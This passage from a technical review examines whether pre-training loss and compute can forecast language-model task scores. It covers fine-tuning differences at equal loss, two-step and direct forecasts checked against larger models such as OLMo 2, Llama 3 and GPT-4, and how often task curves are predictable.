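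The evidence that architecture hardly matters therefore concerns a smooth quantity, the loss on the correct answers. Two architectures with the same loss could still give different probabilities to the incorrect answers and so first beat chance at different points, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not compare.

### Equal loss, different results after fine-tuning

The studies described so far tested models without any training after pre-training, by giving them a question and reading off probabilities. Other researchers first fine-tune the models (train them further on examples of a task) and have found much larger differences between models with the same pre-training loss.

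In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten architectures on C4 with the same tokenizer, then fine-tuned them on a mixture of language-understanding tasks. Three of the models had the same pre-training loss, 1.61, but different scores after fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a collection of such tasks. A standard transformer with 738 million parameters scored 78.3. A Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the network, scored 68.0 with 2.9 billion parameters. An MLP-Mixer of about the same size, which doesn't use attention, scored 58.9.

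Lower loss sometimes went with worse results even within one architecture. When ALBERT, a transformer that reuses the same parameters in every layer, grew from 15 to 34 million parameters, its loss fell from 2.36 to 2.20, but its score on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, also fell, from 77.1 to 27.3. In architectures closer to the standard transformer, lower loss went with better results much more consistently. For example, an Evolved Transformer with a loss of 1.62 scored 77.1 on SuperGLUE.

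The experiments differ in several ways, so this result may not contradict the finding that architecture hardly matters. Tay and colleagues tested more unusual designs and trained their models to process an input with one network and produce an output with another, rather than to continue a text. They suggest that many SuperGLUE tasks require comparing two pieces of text within the input, which some designs without attention are poorly suited to do. Neither team tested its models both with and without fine-tuning, so these two studies can't show how much of the disagreement comes from fine-tuning.

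The shape of a network can matter as well as its type. In *Scale Efficiently* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021), a wide transformer with 12 layers had better perplexity than a narrower one with 32 layers, but scored lower on SuperGLUE after fine-tuning (76.5 against 79.9). The team accepted that very large models beat tiny ones, but argued that developers usually choose between models of similar size, where the one with better perplexity can perform worse after fine-tuning.

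*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) removed the differences in architecture. The team generated artificial text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models until their loss was almost that low. The models learned to fill in hidden tokens. The team often tested them with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations while the model itself stays unchanged.

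On text from an artificial grammar, a normally trained model reached a loss of 3.204, and the probe classified 89.9% of the examples in one task correctly. A second model of the same design, trained with an additional objective meant to make it less useful for other tasks, reached almost the same loss, 3.206, but the probe got only 83.1%. The lowest possible loss, 3.196, belongs to a "lookup table", an imaginary model whose internal activations are the correct probabilities for each hidden token. The probe's calculated accuracy on it was 71.2%. Larger models, and models that continued training after their loss had stopped falling, also did better at equal loss.

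Liu and colleagues think the explanation is flatness. A model is in a flat region if small changes to its parameters barely affect its loss. In their experiments the flatter models did better, and they proved that, under certain assumptions, ordinary training drifts towards flatter regions once the loss is as low as it can go. Developers of real language models can't get close to that point, so it is unclear how much this matters for them. Flatness also did not predict downstream performance in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Sagawa and Kojima, 2026), which tested models trained on written formulas for molecules. The models' pre-training loss kept falling as training continued, but their linear-probe results tended to get worse on 26 of 36 tasks.

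### Longer training, worse fine-tuning

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) separated the two kinds of test most clearly, in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, by testing the same checkpoints before and after fine-tuning. Their base model, the open 1-billion-parameter OLMo-1B, kept improving on every task up to 3 trillion training tokens. They then fine-tuned the checkpoints to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one from 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on a test of following instructions and by about 2% on science questions. It was no better than a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens.

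To find out why, they trained much smaller models from scratch and added random noise to their parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained longer. Early in training, the model improved faster than it became fragile, so the noisy version improved too. Later, the growing fragility outweighed the improvement, and the noisy version got worse. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. A lower learning rate limits the damage, but the model may then learn less of the new task.

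The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single training run in which the learning rate changed over time, and that could have contributed to the result. The smaller models avoid this problem because each had its own complete learning-rate schedule. The team didn't see the effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so the effect may require far more training per parameter than most large models get.

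Liu and colleagues found that longer training made models easier to adapt, but Springer and colleagues found that it made them harder to adapt. Springer and colleagues point out that the models in the earlier study had already converged, which models trained on web text rarely do. OLMo-1B, which they tested, was still learning. In a simplified mathematical version of the problem, the more a model learns, the more later changes to it can damage.

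A prompted test, like pre-training loss, depends only on the probabilities a model gives to text. If two models give the same probabilities to every possible continuation of a question, they get the same score, even if they differ internally. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so a fine-tuned model's score also depends on what the model has stored internally and how easily new training disrupts it. Average loss contains little information about either. A loss threshold measured on base models may therefore not hold after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

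### Moving a threshold to another corpus

The loss-to-loss law shows what happens to a threshold when the data changes. Suppose that an ability begins when a model's loss on the correct answers falls to some value T. Solving the law for the pre-training loss gives the threshold

η = E_x + ((T − E_y)/K)^(1/κ)

All four constants on the right depend on the training corpus, so the threshold does too. Suppose an ability begins when the loss on HellaSwag answers falls to 2.4. For models trained on FineWeb-Edu, the published constants put the threshold at a pre-training loss of about 2.30. For models trained only on the code in StarCoder, the floor E_y is 2.48, so no amount of training would be enough. The floors are uncertain, but a corpus with too little relevant text could plausibly prevent models from gaining an ability at any pre-training loss.

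A model trained on other data could therefore reach Du and colleagues' loss threshold of about 2.2 without being able to answer exam questions, or could answer them at a higher loss. The average shift between corpora is 0.11 bits per byte, or about 0.3 nats per token at roughly four bytes per token. If the threshold moved by a similar amount, the change would be about six times the 0.05-nat error that was enough to make a compute estimate wrong by a factor of about two.

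Developers have better reason to reuse a loss threshold when they keep the same training corpus and change the tokenizer or switch between common architectures. This applies only if they measure loss in bits per byte and test the model without fine-tuning. Even then, the evidence comes from models' losses on answers, not from observations of when abilities appear.

A threshold based on the loss on the correct answers may apply across training corpora better than one based on pre-training loss. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues plotted error rates against the loss on the correct answers, models from all six corpora fell roughly on one trend for each task, whereas each corpus had its own trend when they used pre-training loss. But at high losses, where an ability would first appear, they saw possible exceptions on HellaSwag and on SciQ, a set of science questions.

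## Forecasts checked against larger models

Researchers can test whether ability is predictable by fitting a curve on small models, predicting the score of a much larger one, and comparing the prediction with the result. Several teams have done this since 2023, and many of their predictions came close. Whether these results are evidence that the onset of an ability is predictable depends on what the small models could already do.

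Some of these forecasts first predict a loss (the loss step) and then use that loss to predict a task score (the score step). Others predict the score directly from compute.

### Forecasting an average over many tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the web-based corpora C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb, and measured each model's loss on held-out text from C4. To predict loss, they fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula to five small training runs, the largest with 411 million parameters. The formula predicted the losses of two larger models trained on RedPajama to within 0.7%. One had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 900 billion tokens, and the other had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 138 billion tokens. Each used more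 than 200 times the compute of the five small runs combined.

The score step predicts the average error rate on 17 tasks from the loss L:

Err(L) = ε − k × e^(−γL)

where ε, k and γ are fitted constants. At high loss the error rate is close to ε. As the loss falls, the error rate drops slowly at first and then faster. There is no threshold anywhere on this curve.

The score step needed more compute than the loss step. Gadre and colleagues added a sixth run, with 1.4 billion parameters, which brought the total to about a twentieth of the compute of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The table gives the misses for that model, as a percentage of the true error rate. (LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, and OpenBookQA asks elementary science questions.)

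| Training corpus | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.9% |

The averages are far more predictable than the single tasks, partly because errors on different tasks cancel out. If the errors on 17 tasks were independent, the error on their average would be about a quarter of a typical single-task error. The 0.05% error is probably also partly luck, since the same method was off by 2.9% on RefinedWeb and by 3.6% for the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. Without the sixth run, the error rises from 0.05% to 10.6%.

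Most people also want to know how a model will do on a particular task, which an average doesn't show. If a model's true error rate on HellaSwag were 30%, a forecast that missed by 80% of that rate would be either 54% or 6%.

Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks from a collection of 46. To measure signal instead of noise, they kept the tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had beaten chance by 10 percentage points or more, which excluded MMLU. They report that adding tasks like MMLU doesn't invalidate their results, but they left harder tests to future work. A later reanalysis of the 46 tasks, covered in the next section, is less encouraging.

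### A two-step forecast with numbers

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast how two open OLMo 2 models would perform on single tasks. One target model had 7 billion parameters and about 4 trillion training tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. The researchers trained a "ladder" of 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each size four times, with 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter. The whole ladder used less than 1% of the compute of the two targets. The targets used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder model.

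They scored the models by ranked classification, in which the model never sees the options side by side and the option whose text has the lowest loss counts as its choice. The loss they forecast was the loss on the correct answer, in bits per byte. For MMLU, the fitted loss step was

L = 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24 + 0.45

and the fitted score step was

accuracy = 1 − 0.74/(1 + e^(−4.83 × (L − 0.62)))

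The score step uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. At high loss it flattens at 26%, close to the chance level of 25%, and at very low loss it approaches 100%. Bhagia and colleagues fitted it to about 1,400 checkpoints from the ladder. They also added one artificial point, with a loss of zero and an accuracy of 100%, to fix the upper end of the curve, where they had no data.

For the smaller target, N is 6.9 billion and D is 3.95 trillion. The size term is 38.07/183, or 0.208, and the data term is 100.09/1,055, or 0.095. Adding 0.45 gives a loss of 0.753. In the score step, the exponent is −4.83 × 0.133, or −0.64, and e^(−0.64) is 0.53. The forecast accuracy is 1 − 0.74/1.53, or about 52%. The same arithmetic for the smallest and largest ladder models shows how far the forecast extrapolated.

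| Model | Size term | Data term | Loss on correct answers | Accuracy from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million parameters, 3.8 billion tokens | 0.475 | 0.502 | 1.43 | 27% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, 256 billion tokens | 0.306 | 0.183 | 0.94 | 39% |
| 6.9 billion parameters, 3.95 trillion tokens (target) | 0.208 | 0.095 | 0.75 | 52% |

The target model actually scored about 49%. Bhagia and colleagues used unrounded constants and missed by only 0.6 points, so the rest of the gap probably comes from rounding the constants to two decimals. Changing the exponent from 0.23 to 0.235 moves the forecast by nearly 2 points because, as with the Chinchilla constants, small errors in an exponent grow over a long extrapolation.

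The next table gives the forecast errors for all eight tasks in percentage points. The forecasts in the last two columns use the loss on general web text from C4 instead of the loss on the correct answers.

| Task | 7B, answer loss | 13B, answer loss | 7B, C4 loss | 13B, C4 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
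| Social IQa (social situations) | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

Forecasts using the answer loss missed by an average of 3.8 points for the smaller target model and 4.2 for the larger. They were within about 2 points on half the tasks but far off on the two ARC tests. On ARC-Easy, most of the error came from the loss step, which predicted losses 13% and 16% too high, so both models did better than forecast.

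A forecaster can partly tell in advance which forecasts to distrust. On some tasks, the loss of the largest ladder model jumped around from one late checkpoint to the next, and those tasks tended to have larger misses in the score step. Over ten tasks, the correlation was 0.82. (Two of the ten, WinoGrande and BoolQ, were so noisy that the team left them out of the main results.)

General loss did slightly better than the answer loss, missing by about 2.0 points on average over the eight tasks, compared with 3.5 for the answer loss. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend the answer loss, because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions, and because loss on web text may not work for tasks unlike web text. But they compared these options on the target models themselves, so a forecaster choosing before those models existed would not have known which to prefer on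 each task.

The team also used the ladder to forecast the scores of a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 6 trillion tokens, which took nearly 600 times the compute of the largest ladder model. The errors grew, but they were still smaller on the less noisy tasks. Shrinking the ladder increased the errors more. When the ladder used only 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's compute, instead of 3.2%, the error on MMLU rose from 1.3% of the score to about 12%.

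### Llama 3 and FLP

Bhagia and colleagues followed Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models in using an S-shaped curve to convert loss into a score. Meta had forecast how its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, would score on the ARC-Challenge benchmark. It predicted the model's loss on the correct answers from models trained with up to 10²² operations. The 405-billion-parameter model was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 3,800 times as many. The forecast was only slightly below the actual score.

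The score step, from loss to accuracy, required much less extrapolation. Meta fitted it to the small models and to its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which had used about 8 × 10²³ operations. The new model used about 46 times as many. Older models can be included in the fit only if they follow the same curve from loss to accuracy as the new ones. Experiments with different training corpora suggest that this is more likely for the loss on correct answers than for pre-training loss.

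In 2024, Yangyi Chen and colleagues introduced FLP (FLOPs, loss, performance), a method that predicts pre-training loss from training compute, then predicts performance from that loss. Using models with up to 3 billion parameters, they predicted the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, with errors of about 5% and 10% respectively.

### Forecasts straight from compute

In 2023, OpenAI published the best-known direct forecast, which predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with automatic tests. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass the tests. OpenAI assumed that the average of −log(pass rate) over a group of problems falls as a power law in compute, and fitted that curve to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It recorded the predictions before GPT-4 had finished training, so it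 could not have chosen the formula after seeing the result.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It reported that the predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

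The exclusions are necessary because the formula uses the logarithm of the pass rate. If a small model fails every attempt at a problem, its measured pass rate is zero, which has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore restricted the forecast to problems that every model in the fit could be expected to solve at least once, given enough attempts. The forecast is impressive evidence that a pass rate can grow predictably over a thousandfold increase in compute, but it provides no evidence about problems that the small models could not solve at all.

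A team at Apple tested a formula of the same kind on more benchmarks. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, they fitted

−log Q = A/C^α

where C is compute and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Q is the score, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. On a four-option test, a score of 40% gives a Q of (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.2.

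The formula gives an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. If u is A/C^α, then Q = e^(−u), and the slope of Q with respect to ln C is α × u × e^(−u). This slope is largest when u is 1 and Q is e^(−1), or about 0.37. The score therefore rises faster and faster until it is 37% of the way from chance to perfect, then rises more slowly. On a four-option test, this change happens at a score of about 53%.

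Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ operations and tested it on models trained with up to 6.7 times more. Its predictions were off by an average of 2.0 points over 12 benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 points on SciQ to 5.6 points on GSM8K, the mathematical word problems. They also tested a more flexible formula that allows a bend (a "broken" power law). Its predictions were off by an average of 2.5 points, although it did better on half of the benchmarks.

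The basic formula applies only at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. To cover other ratios, the team replaced A/C^α with A/N^α + B/D^β, which is the Chinchilla formula without its constant term. Predictions were off by an average of 1.8 points on held-out runs, some of which had far more tokens per parameter than the runs used in the fit.

Forecasting scores directly from compute is much riskier across training recipes than within one, for example when the target model comes from another developer. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that predicts scores from training compute and prompt length. The team fitted it to versions of two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, so the compute part of the curve rests on practically two points. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which used about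 five times as much compute as the larger of the two, the forecasts missed by 0.2 points on arithmetic, 3.1 on common sense and 2.5 on translation. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, the common-sense forecast missed by less than 1 point. But Google's Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters beat its common-sense forecast by 26 points, even though it used less compute than either model in the fit.

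### One step or two

Krajewski and colleagues argue that two-step forecasts compound errors. The score step starts from the predicted loss, so a small error in that loss grows where the curve from loss to score is steep. In the MMLU example, an error of 0.01 bits per byte changes the predicted accuracy by about 0.8 points. The score step then adds its own error.

Some of the clearest support for this argument comes from Bhagia and colleagues, who favor two-step forecasts. They tried a third kind of loss, which takes the wrong options into account as well as the right one. When they used the target's true loss, this measure predicted accuracy better on average than the loss on the correct answer did. But its values lie very close together. On PIQA, which has two options, a model that guesses has a loss of 0.69 and a model with 83% accuracy has a loss of 0.65, so forecasting the loss to within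 5% would not be enough to tell them apart. The complete two-step forecasts for MMLU missed by 9.0 and 10.4 points with this loss, compared with 0.6 and 0.3 points with the loss on the correct answer.

The Apple team also compared one-step and two-step forecasts on its own models. It fitted each method to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and tested the forecasts on the larger ones.

| Method | Average miss on larger models (points) | Typical deviation on models in the fit (points) |
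|---|---|---|
| Direct, power law | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Direct, with a bend | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Two-step, straight line from loss to score | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Two-step, S-shaped curve from loss to score | 4.7 | 1.7 |

(The average for the power law is 1.5 points here and 2.0 in the team's main results.)

The direct formulas were clearly more accurate in this comparison, but it doesn't establish that compounding was the reason. On average, the two-step curves in the table already fit the small models worse, so part of their larger extrapolation error may come from using curves of the wrong shape. These averages conflict with Krajewski and colleagues' statement that the two-step curves often fit the small models better and still extrapolate worse, which would point to compounding.

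Bhagia and colleagues got the opposite result. When they merged their two steps into one formula, the average error rose above 30 points. Their merged formula had seven free constants, while the Apple power law has two. They also extrapolated further, by a factor of 80 to 200 in compute, compared with at most 6.7 for the Apple team. Neither team tested the other's direct formula over the other's extrapolation range. The number of constants, and how well the data constrain them, may matter more than the number of steps.

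Keeping the loss step is useful even if it makes forecasts somewhat less accurate, because the forecaster can see which step caused an error. Bhagia and colleagues measured the error in each step separately, so they could trace the ARC-Easy misses mainly to the predicted loss. A direct forecast would not have let them locate the error.

Using loss as an intermediate step also makes better use of the data. Checkpoints from the middle of a run fall on roughly the same loss-to-accuracy curve as finished models, so 16 training runs could supply about 1,400 points for one fit. Gadre and colleagues found that loss can be extrapolated much further than accuracy from the same small models.

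The most important reason to forecast onset in two steps, first loss and then score, is that loss keeps changing while the score is stuck at chance. A formula that predicts the score directly has no trend to fit in that range. A two-step forecast can still predict loss there, and lacks data only for the step from loss to score.

It isn't always clear which loss to use. The loss on the correct answer is a natural choice for multiple-choice questions, but Krajewski and colleagues point out that programming tests have no obvious equivalent, because many different programs can be correct. Their direct formula also worked for HumanEval, a programming test, where its predictions were off by an average of 1.7 points.

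### What the small models could already do

The forecasts vary widely in distance and accuracy, but nearly all of them began with models that had at least some of the ability.

| Forecast | Models in the fit | Distance in compute | Task | Miss | Were the models in the fit above chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | Six runs, up to 1.4 billion parameters | Over 20 times all six together | Average of 17 tasks | 0.05% to 3.6% of the error rate | Yes, the team chose tasks on which a small model was |
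| Meta, Llama 3 | Up to 10²² operations, plus Llama 2 for the score step | About 3,800 times (loss), 46 times (score) | ARC-Challenge | Slightly too low | Yes for Llama 2 |
| Bhagia and colleagues | 16 runs, up to 1.3 billion parameters | 80 and 200 times the largest | Eight tasks | 0.3 to 11.1 points | The largest on all eight, the smallest barely on MMLU |
| Chen and colleagues, FLP | Up to 3 billion parameters | To 7 and 13 billion parameters | Several benchmarks | About 5% and 10% | Yes in the score step |
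| OpenAI, GPT-4 | At most a thousandth of the target's compute | At least 1,000 times | HumanEval without the hardest problems | Small on most groups | Yes, on every problem included |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ operations | Up to 6.7 times | 12 benchmarks | 2.0 points on average | Yes, by at least 5 points |
| Montgomery and colleagues | Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters | Up to 13 times | Arithmetic, common sense, translation | 0.2 to 26 points | Yes on common sense, judging by the fitted curve |

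In several cases this was a deliberate choice. The Apple team dropped every run that scored less than 5 points above chance because such scores varied too much, and taking the logarithm amplifies that variation. On a four-option test, −log Q is 3.6 for a score of 27%, 4.3 for 26% and infinite for 25%, so one or two lucky guesses per hundred questions can ruin the fit.

Taken literally, the Apple formula implies that there is no onset, because Q is above zero at any amount of compute and is merely too small to notice when compute is low. If that were true, a forecaster could extend the curve to lower compute and calculate where a score would first rise visibly above chance. But the team dropped the runs that could test this. The calculation would also come too late to be useful, since finding A and α takes several models that are already past that point.

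FLP has the same limitation. Berti and colleagues list it among the methods for predicting emergent abilities, but as Krajewski and colleagues describe it, its curve from loss to score covers only the region after emergence. The curve predicts how quickly an ability will improve once it has appeared, but the forecaster has to supply the point at which it appears.

The Apple team writes that its forecasts become reliable only beyond a certain amount of compute, which differs from task to task, and that fits below it can be brittle. The team also trained a set of models on C4 alone. These stayed at chance on the code and mathematics tests up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, and the formula could be fitted only to the eight benchmarks on which the models scored more than 10 points above chance. A forecaster with only the C4 models could not have used the formula to tell whether more compute would bring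 those abilities or whether the corpus lacked what they required.

Some models in the OLMo ladder were near the bottom of the curve. On MMLU, the formula puts the smallest at 27%, just above chance, and the forecast still worked. But the larger ladder models had clearly begun to improve, and their checkpoints determined the shape of the curve. In a harder format of the same questions, the model sees all the options together and has to answer with a letter. The small models did no better than chance in this format, and Bhagia and colleagues could not use them to fit the step that predicts scores.

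They looked at the two large models' checkpoints instead. Early in training, both models guessed. Their scores rose rapidly after about 70,000 training steps for the 7-billion-parameter model and about 20,000 for the 13-billion-parameter one. Within each model, the rise came at nearly the same step on every task, which suggests the models were learning how to answer with a letter rather than gaining knowledge of each subject. After that, the scores grew slowly and steadily.

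The two models began to improve after about 290 billion and 170 billion training tokens. Given their sizes, that is roughly 1.2 × 10²² and 1.3 × 10²² operations, or almost the same amount of compute. With only two models, this may be a coincidence. The largest ladder model used about a sixth as much compute.

The team could not fit an S-shaped curve to the whole rise. The two models also followed different curves from loss to accuracy in this format, although all the ladder models had shared one in the easier format. So the team fitted a separate curve to each model, using only checkpoints from the slow, steady phase. The final MMLU forecasts missed by only 0.3 and 0.4 points, but the team could not make them until the 13-billion-parameter model was a quarter of the way through training and the 7-billion-parameter model was halfway through, long after both had learned to answer.

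## How often task scores follow a simple curve

Gadre and colleagues tested their models on 46 tasks but forecast the average score on only 17, which they chose because small models could already do them. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how typical such tasks are by plotting the scores on all 46 against the models' loss on held-out text. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved along a smooth, predictable curve.

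This is consistent with the evidence that models with equal loss tend to get equal scores. If every model falls on one curve, loss determines the score, but the curve can still be flat, jagged or falling. Forecasters need the curve to be simple as well as shared, because otherwise they can't use small models' scores to predict those of larger ones.

### Six kinds of curve

Lourie and colleagues took Gadre and colleagues' formula for average error across tasks, Err = ε − k × e^(−γL), and fitted it to each task separately. The formula makes the error rate a straight-line function of e^(−γL), which is easy to extrapolate. Lourie and colleagues published a measure of fit for each task, but they sorted the tasks by how the plots looked, using informal definitions.

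The table lists their six classes, with examples from several studies, including DataDecide (Magnusson and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of models trained on 25 different corpora.

| Class | What the score does as loss falls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Rises, with little scatter | HellaSwag in Gadre and colleagues' models |
| Inverse | Falls | Questions that contradict common knowledge (see below) |
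| Nonmonotonic | Switches between rising and falling | CommonsenseQA in Gadre and colleagues' models |
| Noisy | Rises, with a lot of scatter | WinoGrande in Bhagia and colleagues' ladder |
| Trendless | Stays flat, or scatters too much to show a trend | BoolQ in the DataDecide models |
| Breakthrough | Stays flat, rises abruptly, then levels off | MMLU answered with a letter, in the OLMo 2 models |

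In inverse scaling, models get worse at a task as they get better at predicting text. As an invented example, suppose a user tells a model that a week has nine days and asks how many days there are in two weeks. A small model may not strongly associate "two weeks" with "14 days", so it sometimes follows the prompt and answers 18. A larger model may have learned that association so well that it answers 14 instead. A still larger model may follow the prompt reliably, and the score recovers. Researchers call this fall and recovery U-shaped scaling. A forecaster who had data only from the fall would predict further decline instead of the recovery.

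Multiple-choice scores can also fall because of how the test works. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* traces much of the difficulty of predicting these scores to the wrong options, whose probabilities also change with scale. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 30% and the most tempting wrong option 25%, while a larger model gives them 36% and 40%. The loss on the correct option falls from 1.20 to 1.02 nats, but the model's answer changes from right to wrong. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires forecasting the probability of each wrong option too.

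Average accuracy across several tasks can follow a smooth curve even when individual tasks don't. If four tasks improve by 5 points and a fifth gets 5 points worse, the average rises by 3 points and doesn't show the fifth task's decline. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plotted average accuracy on five tasks, including HellaSwag and OpenBookQA, against held-out loss and found a single curve across all model sizes and methods of stretching limited training data. The average excluded GSM8K, TriviaQA and HumanEval. Accuracy on those three was close to chance, so the paper used the loss on the correct answers instead.

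### The text used to measure loss

To compare models trained on different corpora, researchers have to choose a held-out text and measure every model's loss on it. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre and colleagues' models trained on C4 with those trained on RedPajama, measuring loss once on held-out text from C4 and once on a collection of code in 100 programming languages. The table shows which training corpus seems to give the better score at a given loss. CoQA is a test of answering questions in a conversation about a passage.

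| Task | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | No difference | C4 |
| CoQA | RedPajama | C4 |

Both columns use the same models and scores. At equal loss on code, a model trained on C4 scores better on a test written in English than one trained on RedPajama, probably because C4 contains very little code and RedPajama contains a lot. A model trained on C4 has to be good at English before it predicts code even moderately well, so at equal code loss it is likely to be the stronger model in English.

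So a plot of score against loss can't show which of two corpora is better, though a developer can still compare the scores of models trained with equal compute. The result also makes it harder to apply a loss threshold from one corpus to another. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had shown that changing the training corpus shifts the curve relating loss to task performance. Here the direction of the apparent difference also depends on the text used to measure loss, so a threshold means little unless its author names both that text and the training corpus.

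### The same task in two laboratories

Ten of the tasks also appear in DataDecide. Lourie and colleagues measured the C4 loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints, from models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, to plot them on the same axis as Gadre and colleagues' models. Three tasks behaved differently in the two sets of models.

On CommonsenseQA, the score went up and down in Gadre and colleagues' models but followed a clean curve in DataDecide. On MMLU, the score rose in both sets of models, but the rise had a different shape and a very different amount of scatter in each. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the score showed a trend in Gadre and colleagues' models but not in the DataDecide models.

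The laboratories used different test software. One program gives five worked examples in every prompt, and the other varies the number by task. The programs also word the prompts differently and sometimes differ in whether they show the model the answer options or only have it score each answer's text. Gadre and colleagues' version of CommonsenseQA has fewer options per question, so random guessing scores higher. The models also differ in architecture. The comparison can't show which of these differences changed the curves, but it does show that a CommonsenseQA result is a result for one particular way of asking the questions.

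Lourie and colleagues excluded Social IQa, one of the ten tasks, from their analysis because one version of the test software had an incorrect answer key. Gadre and colleagues had used that version for at least some of their experiments.

### Noise and narrow ranges

Some of the irregularity comes from measurement noise. On a four-option test with 200 questions, a model that guesses at random will typically score about 3 percentage points above or below the expected 25%. With 10,000 questions, the typical deviation is 0.4 points. A small but real improvement can therefore look like noise on one test and like a clean curve on a longer but otherwise identical test.

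A narrow range of losses can also hide a trend. If a score rises by 10 points for each nat that the loss falls, models whose losses span 0.2 nats will differ by only 2 points, and the scatter on a short test will obscure the difference. Lourie and colleagues give this explanation for BoolQ: the DataDecide models covered too small a range, and the trend was easier to see in Gadre and colleagues' models, which covered a wider one. BoolQ is therefore weak evidence that a task can scale differently in two laboratories, and CommonsenseQA is much stronger evidence.

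Developers don't need a curve for some decisions, such as choosing training data. DataDecide tested whether small models can show which of 25 corpora will produce the best model with 1 billion parameters. Magnusson and colleagues found that comparing the corpora at a single small size worked as well as fitting scaling laws, or better. Metrics based on the probability of the correct answer predicted the ranking with 0.01% of the larger model's compute. A ranking can be correct without predicting the best model's score or when it will first beat chance.

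### Poor tuning can hide a law

Even the scaling law for loss can be missed when researchers try too few combinations of training settings at each model size. In their 2026 study *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues could see no law in small models with 4 combinations per size. With 16, the points were still too scattered for a reliable fit. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and they needed 256 for an accurate one.

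Small models need more searching than large ones because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore give a 28% chance of getting that close with the smaller model and a 73% chance with the larger one. The smaller model needs 16 tries to reach 73%. If a team makes the same few attempts at every size, its small models will end up further from their best achievable loss than its large ones, and by amounts that depend on luck.

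Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the 28 irregular tasks in the 2025 survey, because those plots show scores against the loss each model actually reached. If models with equal loss have equal ability, a badly tuned model has a higher loss and a correspondingly lower score, so it stays on the curve. Poor tuning better explains failed forecasts that start from model size or compute, because a badly tuned model doesn't reach the loss the forecaster expected.

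The 2026 study relies on this link between loss and ability. The team compared two transformer designs, one with a normalization step before each layer's main operation and one with the step after it. On several tasks that small models can do, such as ARC-Easy, both designs showed the same relationship between loss and accuracy. The team concludes that a researcher who keeps the data fixed can use loss to choose between designs, even if they can't forecast any particular score.

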